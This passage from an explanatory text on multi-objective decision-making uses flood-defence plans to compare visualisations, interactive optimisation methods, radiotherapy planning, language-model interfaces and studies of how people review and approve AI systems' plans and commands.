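A parallel-coordinates plot gives each objective a vertical axis and draws each plan as a line running through all the axes. If the best value is always at the top, two lines that cross between a pair of axes indicate a conflict between those objectives, because the plan that is better on one is worse on the other. If the lines don't cross, the same plan is better on both.

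The five undominated flood plans form ten pairs, so at most ten crossings can appear between two neighbouring axes:

| Neighbouring axes | Crossings |
|---|---|
| Cost and homes | 9 |
| Homes and years | 8 |
| Homes and wetland | 8 |
| Cost and wetland | 3 |
| Years and wetland | 3 |
| Cost and years | 0 |

Readers can easily compare only adjacent axes. If the engineer orders the axes cost, homes, years, wetland, the plot has 20 crossings and clearly shows that protecting homes conflicts with both low cost and speed. Plotting the same plans and figures in the order cost, years, wetland, homes gives only 11 crossings. The lines between the first three axes hardly cross, and the conflict between cost and homes is hard to see because those axes are at opposite ends.

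No single order can put homes next to all three objectives it conflicts with, because an axis has at most two neighbours. The engineer could draw a second plot in the order years, cost, wetland, homes. Together, the two plots would put every pair of objectives side by side once. Doing the same for ten objectives would take five plots.

Software can also choose the order of the objectives. *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation* (Gao, Nie and Li, 2019) describes a method that measures how strongly each pair of objectives conflicts and places conflicting ones together. In one test problem with ten objectives, reordering made a conflict between the first and the last much easier to see.

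The direction of the axes matters just as much. If the engineer puts high costs at the top instead of low ones, the nine crossings between cost and homes become one, and a reader who takes crossings as a sign of conflict would conclude that the objectives agree. With hundreds of plans, the lines overlap too much to follow. Most programs therefore let people select a range on one axis, such as costs below £40m, and highlight only the lines that pass through it.

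### Heat maps and radar charts

A heat map is a table with colours in place of numbers or behind them. If dark means good, plan D has one dark cell, for homes, and three pale ones. Gao and colleagues found it easier to see how values were distributed in a heat map than in parallel coordinates, where many identical lines can look like one. But people can't read exact values from shades, and the patterns they notice depend on the order of the rows and columns.

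A radar chart arranges the axes like the spokes of a wheel and joins each plan's scores into a polygon. People can quickly recognise a lopsided shape, but they may also take a larger polygon to mean a better plan. With four spokes, the area is

½ × (cost score + years score) × (homes score + wetland score)

when cost is opposite years and homes is opposite wetland. On the scores from 0 to 1 used earlier, F has an area of 0.41 and C has 0.38. If the engineer swaps the homes and years spokes, C's area rises to 0.50 and F's to only 0.43, so C now looks better. Plan D has an area of zero in any order. It has the best score for homes and the worst for everything else, so its polygon collapses to a line.

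### Projections

A projection squeezes all the objectives into a flat map, with one dot per plan. *RadViz* places an anchor for each objective around a circle and pulls each plan towards the anchors according to its scores:

position = sum of (score × anchor position) / sum of scores

The map can show many plans and reveal groups among them, but it doesn't show how good they are. A plan that scores 0.2 on every objective lands in the same place as one that scores 0.9 on every objective, although the second dominates the first.

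Opposite anchors can also cancel out. If the anchor for cost is opposite the one for years, and the anchor for homes is opposite the one for wetland, flood plans A and F are plotted closer together than any other two, even though A costs £20m and takes two years while F costs £45m and takes five. A three-dimensional version of RadViz adds a measure of how close each solution is to the front, but Gao and colleagues still could not tell from it which solutions dominated others.

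A *self-organising map* is a grid of cells, each with a typical set of scores. The program assigns each plan to the cell it most resembles, then adjusts that cell and its neighbours to match the plan a little better. After many repetitions, neighbouring cells contain similar plans. Colouring the grid once for each objective shows which regions contain plans that are cheap, quick or good for wetland. But different plans can share a cell, and distances on the grid are only a rough guide to how much plans differ. As Osika and colleagues note, methods that reduce many dimensions to two or three generally can't preserve the exact geometry.

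*Preference-Optimal Multi-Metric Weighting for Parallel Coordinate Plots* (2025) combines a map with radar charts. It divides a projection of the solutions into squares and draws a radar chart of the average solution in each, so similar shapes appear near each other. The average may not match any existing solution, so the program must find a nearby point on its estimate of the front.

### Interactive decision maps

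An interactive decision map keeps the original units. It plots two objectives as a curve, draws a separate curve for each of several limits on a third, and puts the remaining objectives on sliders. For the flood plans, the curves could show the most homes the town can protect for a given budget, with one curve for each limit on lost wetland:

| Budget | No wetland lost | Up to 5 hectares | Up to 10 hectares | Up to 30 hectares |
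|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20m | – | 300 (A) | 300 (A) | 300 (A) |
| £35m | – | 300 (A) | 600 (B) | 600 (B) |
| £45m | 500 (F) | 500 (F) | 600 (B) | 600 (B) |
| £50m | 500 (F) | 500 (F) | 800 (C) | 800 (C) |
| £60m | 500 (F) | 500 (F) | 800 (C) | 950 (D) |

A council with £50m can see that raising the wetland limit from five hectares to ten would protect 300 more homes, and that raising it further would protect no more. Setting a slider for building time to three years would leave only A and B.

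This display shows clearly what the council would gain from each concession. But it shows only one slider setting at a time, so a council that never moves the slider may not realise that the time limit excluded C. With ten objectives, there would be seven sliders and too many combinations to try. Choosing which objectives to plot and which to put on sliders could also make some tradeoffs more prominent than others.

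### Linked views

Because each display leaves out different information, many programs show several together. *ParetoLens* has a parallel-coordinates plot, a table and two projections, one that groups solutions by their results and one that groups them by their design. Selecting a solution in one view highlights it in the others, and users can drag the parallel axes into a new order.

Some of its features correct for the weaknesses of projections. When someone points at a solution on the results map, a dashed line connects it to its true nearest neighbour, which may not be the closest dot. Dominated solutions can appear as crosses. In one demonstration with ten objectives, the map had a gap where the optimiser seemed to have missed part of the front. The parallel-coordinates plot showed that several solutions almost matched the apparently missing results, so the gap was probably a distortion.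 In another demonstration, two solutions had similar results but very different designs.

Ma and colleagues built *ParetoLens* for researchers who study evolutionary algorithms, which find solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them. These researchers often test their algorithms on problems whose true front they already know, and much of the display helps them check whether an algorithm has found all of it. That part would be of little use to a town council, which doesn't know the true front. In the evaluation, six experts, two of whom had helped with the design, liked the program and suggested improvements, but Ma and colleagues did not test whether it helped anyone choose a better solution.

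### Can people read the displays?

Gao and colleagues compared six techniques, including parallel coordinates, heat maps and three-dimensional RadViz, on benchmark problems with up to 15 objectives. No technique was best overall. Parallel coordinates and heat maps were fairly reliable for showing tradeoffs, while a projection that tries to preserve distances could be misleading when the front had a complicated shape. The researchers judged the plots themselves, so the study provides evidence of what trained readers can find in each display, but it didn't test how well other people read them.

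In *Impacts of aspect ratio on task accuracy in parallel coordinates*, Garner, Burton and Fernstad (2024) asked 200 ordinary readers to judge how strongly two neighbouring axes were related. Strong negative correlations, which form an obvious X, were about equally easy to judge at every spacing, but spacing affected how well people judged positive ones. With 40 lines and axes spaced a quarter of their height apart, people judged a correlation of 0.76 to be about zero. When the gap was four times the height, they judged it to be about 0.65, but they also tended to see a positive relationship where there was none. Crowding ten objectives onto one screen may therefore hide agreement between objectives more than it hides conflict.

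Another 48 people tried to follow one line across four axes. They did best when the axes were between half their height and their full height apart, so the best spacing depends on the task. Garner and colleagues had planned to include plots with 160 lines but dropped them after almost nobody in a pilot could follow a line. All the plots were static, and highlighting a line would make it much easier to follow.

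The best display can also depend on the number of objectives. *Visualization Psychology for Eye Tracking Evaluation* (2022) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people could judge distances between points efficiently in two-dimensional scatterplots. With up to eight dimensions, they did significantly better with parallel coordinates. *Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids* found that parallel coordinates helped people understand tradeoffs better than a plain table did. It used this understanding as a proxy for sensible decisions, a reasonable assumption that needs testing.

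### Do people choose better?

Very few experiments have tested decision quality directly. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, asked people to choose holiday packages using parallel coordinates, a scatterplot matrix or a table. They first gave participants simpler tasks to make sure they understood the displays. They then measured how well each choice matched the importance the participant had assigned to each attribute.

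The three displays did about equally well on most measures, though tables had a slight advantage and also led to faster decisions. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that parallel coordinates were the most accurate for looking up values. That accuracy did not clearly make parallel coordinates the best display for choosing between options.

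The similar results could mean that the display hardly matters or that the measure was too crude to detect a difference. Dimara and colleagues call for more sensitive measures. Cibulski (2024) argues in *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice* that people form their preferences gradually while they choose, which is another reason for caution. Someone who says that price matters most and then picks an expensive holiday may have learned something from the display.

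In *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) compared scatterplot matrices, parallel coordinates, heat maps and radar charts, with varying numbers of options and objectives. No chart type made people clearly more accurate, but they were faster with heat maps. People seemed to consider only a limited number of objectives, however many the chart contained, and those who often used charts made better choices. If a council asks for a tenth objective, it may therefore get a more crowded chart and still not consider that objective.

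Interactive displays do not always help. In *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems* (Oprean, Spence and colleagues, 2019), 142 people decided how much waste a factory should release into a lake. Some moved sliders and saw the predicted results change, while others saw six example strategies. A strategy's score was the share of random strategies that were farther from the Pareto front, so picking at random would score about 0.5.

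| Task (with two sliders) | Interactive | Static examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two objectives | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Three objectives | 0.43 | 0.57 |

With three objectives, people using the interactive display did slightly worse than random choice. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made people think harder about the problem or given them a good strategy to copy. When the researchers added a third slider to the three-objective task, the two groups did not differ significantly.

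This experiment also shows why people's understanding of a system is a poor measure of how well they decide. Half of the participants saw labels such as "water quality", while the others saw only letters. Those who saw the real labels correctly answered 59% of the questions about how the system worked, compared with 28% for the others, yet they scored lower on two of the single-objective tasks. However, the score measures only closeness to the front, and when a council chooses from a list of undominated plans, every plan on the list is already on the front.

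More recent work has mostly studied how people use displays. Oral, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visualization Support for Early-Career Decision Making*, gave table-based displays to students planning loans and to people looking for jobs. At first, participants focused on a few simple criteria, such as the monthly repayment. The displays prompted them to compare options more systematically and notice things they had neglected. The studies were exploratory and could not establish whether anyone chose a better loan or job.

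A table with bars is the most sensible choice for five flood plans. Tables did at least as well as the alternatives in the 2018 experiment, and councillors already know how to read them. The evidence is too limited to show which display is best for hundreds of plans, but an engineer could use parallel coordinates to find the promising ones and then put those in a table.

### Drawing uncertainty

All of these displays can make predictions look more certain than they are. The obvious remedy is to draw a range around each point, but with many plans the ranges overlap until the tradeoff disappears. Overlapping ranges can also hide a real difference between two plans, as with B and C earlier. It is often clearer to draw a separate curve for each scenario. Suppose the flood plans would protect these numbers of homes:

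| Rainfall | B | C | D | Cost per extra home, B to C | Cost per extra home, C to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 350 | 500 | 850 | £100,000 | £29,000 |
| Typical | 600 | 800 | 950 | £75,000 | £67,000 |
| Light | 700 | 900 | 1,000 | £75,000 | £100,000 |

Three curves would show that D is a bargain in heavy rain and expensive in light rain, which a single curve of averages would hide.

If the engineer can estimate how likely each amount of rain is, the curves can be darker for more likely scenarios. Osika and colleagues distinguish this from *deep uncertainty*, where there isn't enough evidence to assign probabilities. In that case, the engineer should just name the scenarios, because shading would imply that the probabilities are known.

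With more objectives, the front becomes hard to draw even without uncertainty. *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) notes that most earlier work on drawing fronts assumed exact results, and proposes cutting an uncertain front into slices with few enough dimensions to plot. A shaded band on such a slice would show where the best achievable results might lie, but not how plan C might perform. A council about to approve C would also need to see the range of results C might produce.

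In a parallel-coordinates plot, bands for every plan would soon cover the other lines. The program could show a band only for the plan someone selects, or the engineer could add an axis for homes protected in heavy rain. The extra axis would let the council trade reliability against cost, but it would also raise the number of pairs of objectives to compare from six to ten.

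## Exploring tradeoffs interactively

The displays in the last section need a finished set of plans. An optimiser can instead take turns with the council: it shows a plan or two, the council reacts, and the program uses the reaction to look for something better. Researchers sort methods by when the decision-maker states preferences:

- *Before the search.* The council sets weights or targets and gets one plan back. This is quick, but a council that demands 900 homes for £40m does not yet know that £40m protects 600.
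- *After the search.* The program works out the whole Pareto front and the council picks from it. The council sees everything possible, which may mean hundreds of plans.
- *During the search.* The council sees a few plans, adjusts its wishes and tries again.

The main argument for the third approach is that people often discover which tradeoffs they will accept only after seeing a concrete proposal (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, *Let's Have a Conversation*, 2026).

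### Aiming at a target

In the *reference-point method*, which Andrzej Wierzbicki developed around 1980, the council names a desired level for each objective. The program works out how far each plan falls short on each objective and divides the shortfall by that objective's range over the undominated plans, so that pounds and hectares become comparable. It then returns the plan whose worst shortfall is smallest. The full *achievement function*, which the program minimises, is

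largest scaled shortfall + ρ × (sum of the scaled shortfalls)

where ρ is a tiny number such as 0.0001. A shortfall is negative when a plan beats the target.

Suppose the council asks for a cost of £40m, 700 homes protected, four years to build and ten hectares of wetland lost. The ranges are £40m, 650 homes, four years and 30 hectares.

| Plan | Cost | Homes | Years | Wetland | Worst shortfall |
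|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | 0.62 | −0.50 | −0.17 | 0.62 |
| B | −0.13 | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.00 | **0.15** |
| C | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.50 | −0.38 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.25 | −0.33 | 0.31 |

The program returns B, which misses only the homes target. (The ρ term matters when plans tie. A version of B that took four years would also have a worst shortfall of 0.15, and the extra term makes the program prefer the real B.)

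The council sees that B meets its other three targets, so it raises the homes target to 800. B's worst shortfall grows to 0.31 while C's stays at 0.25, so the program now returns C. It switches from B to C when the target reaches about 763 homes. No higher homes target, even all 1,000, makes the program return D, because D is too far from the other targets, and the council has to relax those to see it.

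The council could also explore by changing the weights in weighted adding, but some plans can never come out best that way. Suppose the council cares only about cost and homes. B is best if protecting a home is worth between £50,000 and about £71,000, and D is best above that. C is not the best plan at any value per home, even though no other plan dominates it. Setting targets of £50m and 800 homes returns C immediately. *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (2016) identifies this tendency to favour extreme solutions as a weakness of weighted sums.

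### Other ways to direct the search

Kaisa Miettinen and Marko Mäkelä's *NIMBUS* method starts from a current plan. The person puts each objective into one of five classes: improve it, improve it up to a stated level, keep it as it is, let it worsen down to a stated limit, or let it change freely. At least one objective must improve and at least one must be free to worsen. Starting from B, the council could ask to protect more homes, hold wetland at ten hectares, and let the cost rise to £50m and the building time to five years, which leads to C. If the council refused to wait more than three years, no available plan would protect more homes than B.

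*Pareto Navigator* lets people move continuously along a rough version of the front, which the program builds from a small number of plans. The person sets a direction and watches the predicted results change, and can turn or stop at any time. When they stop, the program looks for a real plan close to that point.

A related method, *E-NAUTILUS*, starts from a deliberately poor set of results. For the town, this could be £60m, 300 homes, six years and 30 hectares. At each step the person picks one of several points that are better on every objective, so they give nothing up, but each pick rules out some plans.

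*Preference learning* requires no targets. The person repeatedly chooses between two plans, and the program uses the choices to fit a *utility function*, a formula for how much the person values each set of results. If the council prefers C to B, for example, equal weights cannot be right, because they gave B a higher score (0.63) than C (0.50). The program discards all weights that contradict the choice and presents another pair.

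| Method | What the person supplies | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | A desired level for each objective | When the person accepts a plan |
| NIMBUS | Objectives to improve, hold or relax, with limits | When the person accepts a plan |
| Pareto Navigator | A direction, with corrections on the way | When the person halts |
| E-NAUTILUS | A choice among a few points | After a preset number of steps |
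| Preference learning | Choices between pairs | When one plan clearly fits the answers, or after a set number of questions |

Choosing between two plans is easy, but the number of comparisons can grow quickly. *Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization with Interactive Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) counts them for the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare objectives and then options in pairs. Six objectives and three options take 33 comparisons. The town's four objectives and five undominated plans would take 46. Programs that choose their questions as they go can ask fewer, because they can skip comparisons that would not affect the result.

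### What people make of these methods

Bekir Afsar, Miettinen and colleagues compared three of these methods with 164 economics students at the University of Málaga. Each student used one method to balance economic, social and environmental objectives. The times below include answering the questionnaire.

| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 64 | 44 | 56 |
| Satisfaction with own performance (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
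| Stopped because they had found a satisfactory solution | 78% | 91% | 71% |
| Started again from the beginning | 9% | 43% | 18% |
| Average time (minutes) | 16.1 | 14.1 | 13.5 |

E-NAUTILUS took longest, yet students found it the least tiring. NIMBUS users were the most frustrated but also the most confident in their final solution. Students who used the reference-point method reported more effort than the others, even though setting targets looks simple. Only 7 of the 56 said their final solution resembled the one they had imagined at the start.

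The researchers suggest using E-NAUTILUS to learn what is possible and then NIMBUS to refine the choice. They did not test that combination, and some of them helped develop the two methods. They also did not analyse which solutions the students picked, so the experiment measures satisfaction and effort but not decision quality.

### Learning or steering?

People searching interactively may stay too close to their starting point, a bias called *anchoring*. Buchanan and Corner tested this with a three-objective problem in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997). The starting point seemed to influence where people finished when they used the Zionts–Wallenius method, which infers the weight of each objective from people's answers about proposed tradeoffs. When people searched freely, the effect was not statistically significant. Buchanan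 and Corner suspect that a more structured method makes anchoring worse, but finding a significant effect in only one group does not establish that the groups differ.

People also tend to stop after a few rounds, according to research by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius reviewed in *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026). The first plan matters more when people take fewer steps.

Preferences can change during the search too. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *preference drift*. A program can detect it when new answers conflict with old ones. If the council ranked B above C in the first round and C above B in the fifth, no single utility function fits both answers. The program can then discard the older answer or give it less weight. But one of the answers could also be a mistake, so it seems safer to ask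 the council which one it stands by.

Shavarani and colleagues also use people's rankings to work out which objectives matter to them. If the council keeps ranking E above B, even though B dominates it, the council probably cares about something the program is not optimising, such as the cemetery on B's route. Inferring that an objective doesn't matter is riskier. Once the search succeeds and every plan on the screen spares nearly all of the wetland, wetland can no longer explain the council's rankings, and the program may wrongly drop it as irrelevant. The researchers added a safeguard against this. They tested their methods on simulated decision-makers whose preferences they changed themselves, so the results show that a program can cope with changing preferences, but not how often or why people's preferences change.

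Some of what looks like drift is just learning about the available plans, which is the purpose of an interactive method. When the council raised its homes target after seeing B, it may have valued each home as much as before and only learned that it could reasonably ask for more. In the Málaga experiment, 99 of the 164 students said that some solutions had surprised them, often because two objectives conflicted more than they had expected.

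A change in how much the council would pay to protect a home is more worrying, because the order in which it saw the plans may have caused the change. The council can check by searching twice, once from A and once from D. If both searches end at C, the starting point probably did not matter. If they end at different plans, the council should compare those two side by side before trusting either search. It could also write down how much it would pay per home before and after searching, and look for a new fact that explains any difference. If it finds one, such as how deep the water would be, it has learned something; otherwise it may have been steered, even if nobody intended it.

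### Radiotherapy

Interactive search is best established in radiotherapy planning. A plan must give a tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it, and the necessary compromises vary with each patient's anatomy. Traditionally, a specialist called a dosimetrist sets numerical goals and runs an optimiser, then adjusts the goals and reruns it until a physician approves the result. The physician may see the tradeoffs only at the end.

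With *Pareto navigation*, the software first calculates a set of undominated plans. *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* (Howard, Meara and colleagues, 2025) describes a common system that calculates 3N + 1 plans for N objectives, or 46 for 15 objectives. Each objective has a slider. Moving one slider improves its objective, usually at the expense of others, and the picture of the dose changes immediately. The user can also lock a limit, such as the maximum dose to the spinal cord, so that no later move breaks it. The software produces the in-between plans by averaging the calculated ones, which works because doses of radiation add up. Averaging a sea wall and a reservoir would not give the town a usable plan. The software then converts the result into instructions that the machine can deliver, which alters the doses slightly.

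Early trials found large benefits. In 2012, David Craft and colleagues found that navigation took about 15 minutes, compared with two to three hours for standard planning, and that physicians almost always preferred the resulting plans. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer* (2013), Wala, Craft and colleagues replanned nine cases, and two oncologists who did not know which plan was which rated all nine new plans as better. In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners* (2015), Kierkels, Visser and colleagues had novices replan 20 head and neck cancers, which took them about 43 minutes per plan, compared with 205 for conventional planning.

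These trials compared different software as well as different ways of working, so a better optimiser might explain some of the improvement. In a later comparison for stomach cancer, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, planning took 37 minutes instead of 91, but a different dosimetrist made each set of plans.

*Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) compared plans made by physicians and dosimetrists for the same 22 patients. The dosimetrists had already made their plans by navigating with sliders, and the treating physicians then did the same, taking 10 minutes on average for prostate cases and 16 for brain tumours. The physicians seemed to learn from navigating, and one remarked "that was a good deal" after a move. Two weeks later, without knowing who had made which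 plan, they preferred the dosimetrist's plan in 12 cases and their own in 5, with no preference in the other 5.

That difference could be due to chance, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that navigation leads people to the plan they most want. Either the physicians' preferences had changed within two weeks, or they had stopped navigating before reaching their favourite plan, or the plans were too similar to rank reliably. A second physician who reviewed the ten prostate cases had the opposite preference, by five to three. The dosimetrists were also experienced and knew what these physicians liked. Navigation by physicians may still be worthwhile to save the dosimetrists' time, but this experiment provides no evidence that it produces better plans.

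The front on the screen can also be wrong. Howard and colleagues generated the plan collection ten times for one patient with identical settings. A dose limit for the upper throat muscles appeared achievable in seven runs and unachievable in the other three. A physician using one of those three would have given up on a limit that could probably be met. In another patient, the final conversion pushed the spinal dose over its limit, and the planner had to start again.

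Some hospitals now skip navigation. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives all objectives equal emphasis and takes the resulting plan without anyone moving a slider. Four dosimetrists judged 82.5% of its early prostate plans acceptable. In a pilot with 41 patients, dosimetrists needed a median of ten minutes to refine its plans. Voet, Dirkx and colleagues (2013) had earlier tested a program that follows a preset list of priorities, in *Toward Fully Automated Multicriterial Plan Generation*. Physicians chose its plans over manual ones for treatment in 97% of cases.

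This suggests that stating preferences before the search works well when many similar cases let a department refine its priorities over time. A town that builds flood defences once in a generation lacks that experience, so it has more to gain from exploring.

### Putting a language model in between

Targets, classes and sliders all require people to think in the optimiser's terms, but several recent systems let them use ordinary language. Ceyhan's review includes LILO and LISTEN. LILO converts written feedback into preferences between pairs of options. In LISTEN, a language model reads a description of what someone wants and picks from a large set of finished options, such as exam timetables.

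In Ceyhan's own system, ParetoChat, a user might write that a plan is too expensive and ask for something faster. The language model translates this into weights, targets, limits or an order of priority, and an ordinary optimiser uses these settings to find a plan. The model then explains the result and the settings used. The optimiser calculates the plan's cost and other results, but the model could misstate them in its explanation, so the user should be able to check the optimiser's figures.

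Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with a second language model in place of the person. A hidden formula determined how much this simulated decision-maker valued each plan. The simulated decision-maker could look up the value of any plan it had seen, but not the formula, so it had to discover its preferences as it went along. The table shows the results for problems where the formula was a weighted sum. The gap is how far the final choice fell below the best undominated plan, as a share of the distance between the best and the worst.

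| Objectives | Plans seen: ParetoChat | Reference point | NIMBUS | Gap: ParetoChat | Reference point | NIMBUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 13 | 14 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 4.2% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 15 | 6.5% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

ParetoChat's simulated user looked at far fewer plans, but the reference-point method found better ones with three or four objectives. When the hidden formula was curved instead of a weighted sum, ParetoChat had the largest gap on every type of problem. Telling the user to continue for at least 15 rounds cut the three-objective gap from 4.2% to 1.7%, so part of the difference came from stopping early.

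*Let's Have a Conversation* also uses simulated decision-makers, to test AI agents over whole conversations about school timetables. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, and they allow a fair comparison because the best answer is known. But simulated users that follow a fixed formula don't reproduce the fatigue or changing preferences of real people. In Ceyhan's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played both the user and the interpreter, which may have made misunderstandings less common than with a person.

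Misunderstandings occurred when Ceyhan tried ParetoChat on real data from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. In one session, the user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay. The model put 80% of the weight on delay, which does not guarantee the minimum. The user asked again and got the same plan, then asked a third time and got a slightly better one. The model made delay the strict first priority only when the user named the right technique, and the resulting plan was dominated by the previous one. The user could tell what had gone wrong because ParetoChat displays its settings.

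Small differences in how an AI system translates a request into numerical targets can change the plan. Suppose the town's council keeps its other targets and asks the system to protect "about three-quarters of the homes". The reference-point method returns B if the system sets the homes target at 750, but C if it sets the target at 775. The council should see the targets and be able to correct them before it looks at the plan.

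## Approving, changing or rejecting an AI system's plan

After an AI system proposes a plan to the council, the council can approve it, edit it, ask for other plans or reject everything. The system can learn from an edit what was wrong with the plan. If the council rejects the plan without explanation, the system can't tell whether the council dislikes the cost, the route or the whole idea of a wall, so the next plan may have the same fault. The council should therefore give a reason when it rejects a plan.

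As in the agenda-setter model, a council that sees only one plan compares it with doing nothing. At the earlier values of £80,000 a protected home and £200,000 a hectare of wetland, every plan except F is better than the existing defences, so the council would approve any of the other five if it saw only that one. It would approve E, which has a surplus of £1.6m, even though C's is £12.4m. Offering one plan makes more sense when a poor choice does little harm or is easy to reverse, as with many of the steps an AI coding agent takes.

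Editing can fix a plan that is nearly right, but its parts often depend on one another. If the council shortened plan C's wall to save £10m, water might flow round the end and flood most of the homes behind it. The system should recalculate the results after any edit, and the council should then vote on the new version.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work and ask permission to run individual commands while it works. Users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

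Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to support a product change. In auto mode, a classifier checks each command and blocks risky ones, so users see far fewer permission requests. The company argued that people approve these requests out of habit, and it had an interest in showing that manual review works poorly.

The higher rejection rate may mean that people read plans more carefully, as Anthropic suggests. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and some users may reject a plan just to request a change. Approving 97% of commands would be right if 97% of them were harmless. About half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically, so the 3% rejection rate covers only the requests that users still had to decide on.

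An approval rate depends on the quality of the plans as well as on the reviewer:

approval rate = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Here g is the share of plans that are good, a is the share of good plans the reviewer approves, and b is the share of bad plans the reviewer approves. Suppose 61% of plans are good. A perfect reviewer approves 61% of all plans, but so does someone who approves 61% at random without reading any. To tell these reviewers apart, we need to know which plans were bad.

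To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

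The testers were not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose may be more careful. The experiment also included no flawed plans, so it can't show how many of the 61% of plans that users approve are bad.

### Asking for reasons, or withholding the recommendation

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether people review suggestions better when they have to explain their decisions. Students in a university data science course wrote short research proposals, and an AI system suggested eight changes to each. Four suggestions were sound and four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented references. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 65 to do the same and write a brief reason for each decision.

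| | No reasons | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time for the other students (seconds) | 121 | 297 |

Writing reasons made students much less likely to accept flawed suggestions but did not clearly change how often they accepted sound ones. On average, students got about 5.8 of the eight decisions right when they wrote reasons and 4.6 when they did not. The difference in how many students accepted every suggestion could be due to chance.

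Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "worth adding", and some students gave the same reason for rejecting several suggestions. The requirement may have worked partly by slowing people down. Half of the suggestions were flawed, which is unusually many. If only one in ten were flawed, the same 24-point drop would prevent 2.4 mistakes in every 100 decisions, and writing reasons would still take much more time. Written reasons therefore suit a few important decisions, such as approving a flood plan, better than hundreds of small ones.

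Another approach is to give people evidence without a recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* did this for one of its five groups. Each text in the experiment was a set of 16 words. Three groups saw the AI system's recommendations, which were right 70% of the time. The recommendations came without additions for one group, with an explanation for another, and with tools for exploring other interpretations for the third.

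Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence than people working alone to say that a theme was present. Their decision criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower. Suppose someone working alone finds the theme in 50% of the sets that contain it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. A shift of 0.34 would raise these rates to 63% and 17%. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no clear shift, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw a plain recommendation.

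People working alone leaned strongly towards "no", so the shift towards "yes" could correct some of their errors while causing others. The shift would matter more for a council if approving a bad plan did much more harm than rejecting a good one. Participants who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but recommendations shifted their criterion just as much. The experiment gives a council some reason to look at the evidence before it hears a recommendation, though not to expect more accurate decisions from doing so.

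### Planning together

People can also influence a plan before it is finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, calls this *co-planning*. The developer and the agent might draft a plan together, or the developer might write part of the solution and let the agent build on it. Some tools separate planning from action. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent with a plan mode that lets it read files but not change them, so a developer who rejects a plan has no file changes to undo.

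*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people who used an AI agent as a daily assistant. They could add, rewrite or split the steps of a plan before the agent carried it out. The agent turned each main step into an action, so a mistake in the plan could make the result wrong. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) adds tools for larger changes, letting people comment on one part of a plan or rearrange its structure.

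Even people who can edit a plan may not notice the decisions implicit in it. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues (2026) present a coding assistant that presents design decisions to the programmer one at a time, as yes-or-no questions. For a website that manages conference submissions, one question might be whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. The programmer reads an argument for each answer, chooses one, and can add a comment. Aporia keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests to check that the program follows them.

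Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one 25-minute task and Claude Code, which usually presents a whole plan, for another. Both tools ran on the same model. The programmers then described from memory how their programs behaved, and their descriptions contradicted the code on 4.7% of points with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. For example, one programmer believed outsiders could see nothing, but the program let them open the papers.

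With Aporia, the programmers made about three times as many decisions but reported a similar workload. Nine said it raised issues they had not considered. After using Claude Code, one programmer realised while filling in the questionnaire that they had approved the plan too carelessly.

This is promising evidence that separate questions help people understand what they have approved, but the study was small, and something other than the questions may explain part of the benefit. The programmers rated the list of decisions as Aporia's most useful feature, and most paid little attention to the tests. Because the tasks had a fixed length, the study does not show whether Aporia saves time. At least one programmer admitted to clicking "yes" without much thought, and several said they would prefer an ordinary agent for small edits or when they already had clear goals.

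### Courses of action in military trials

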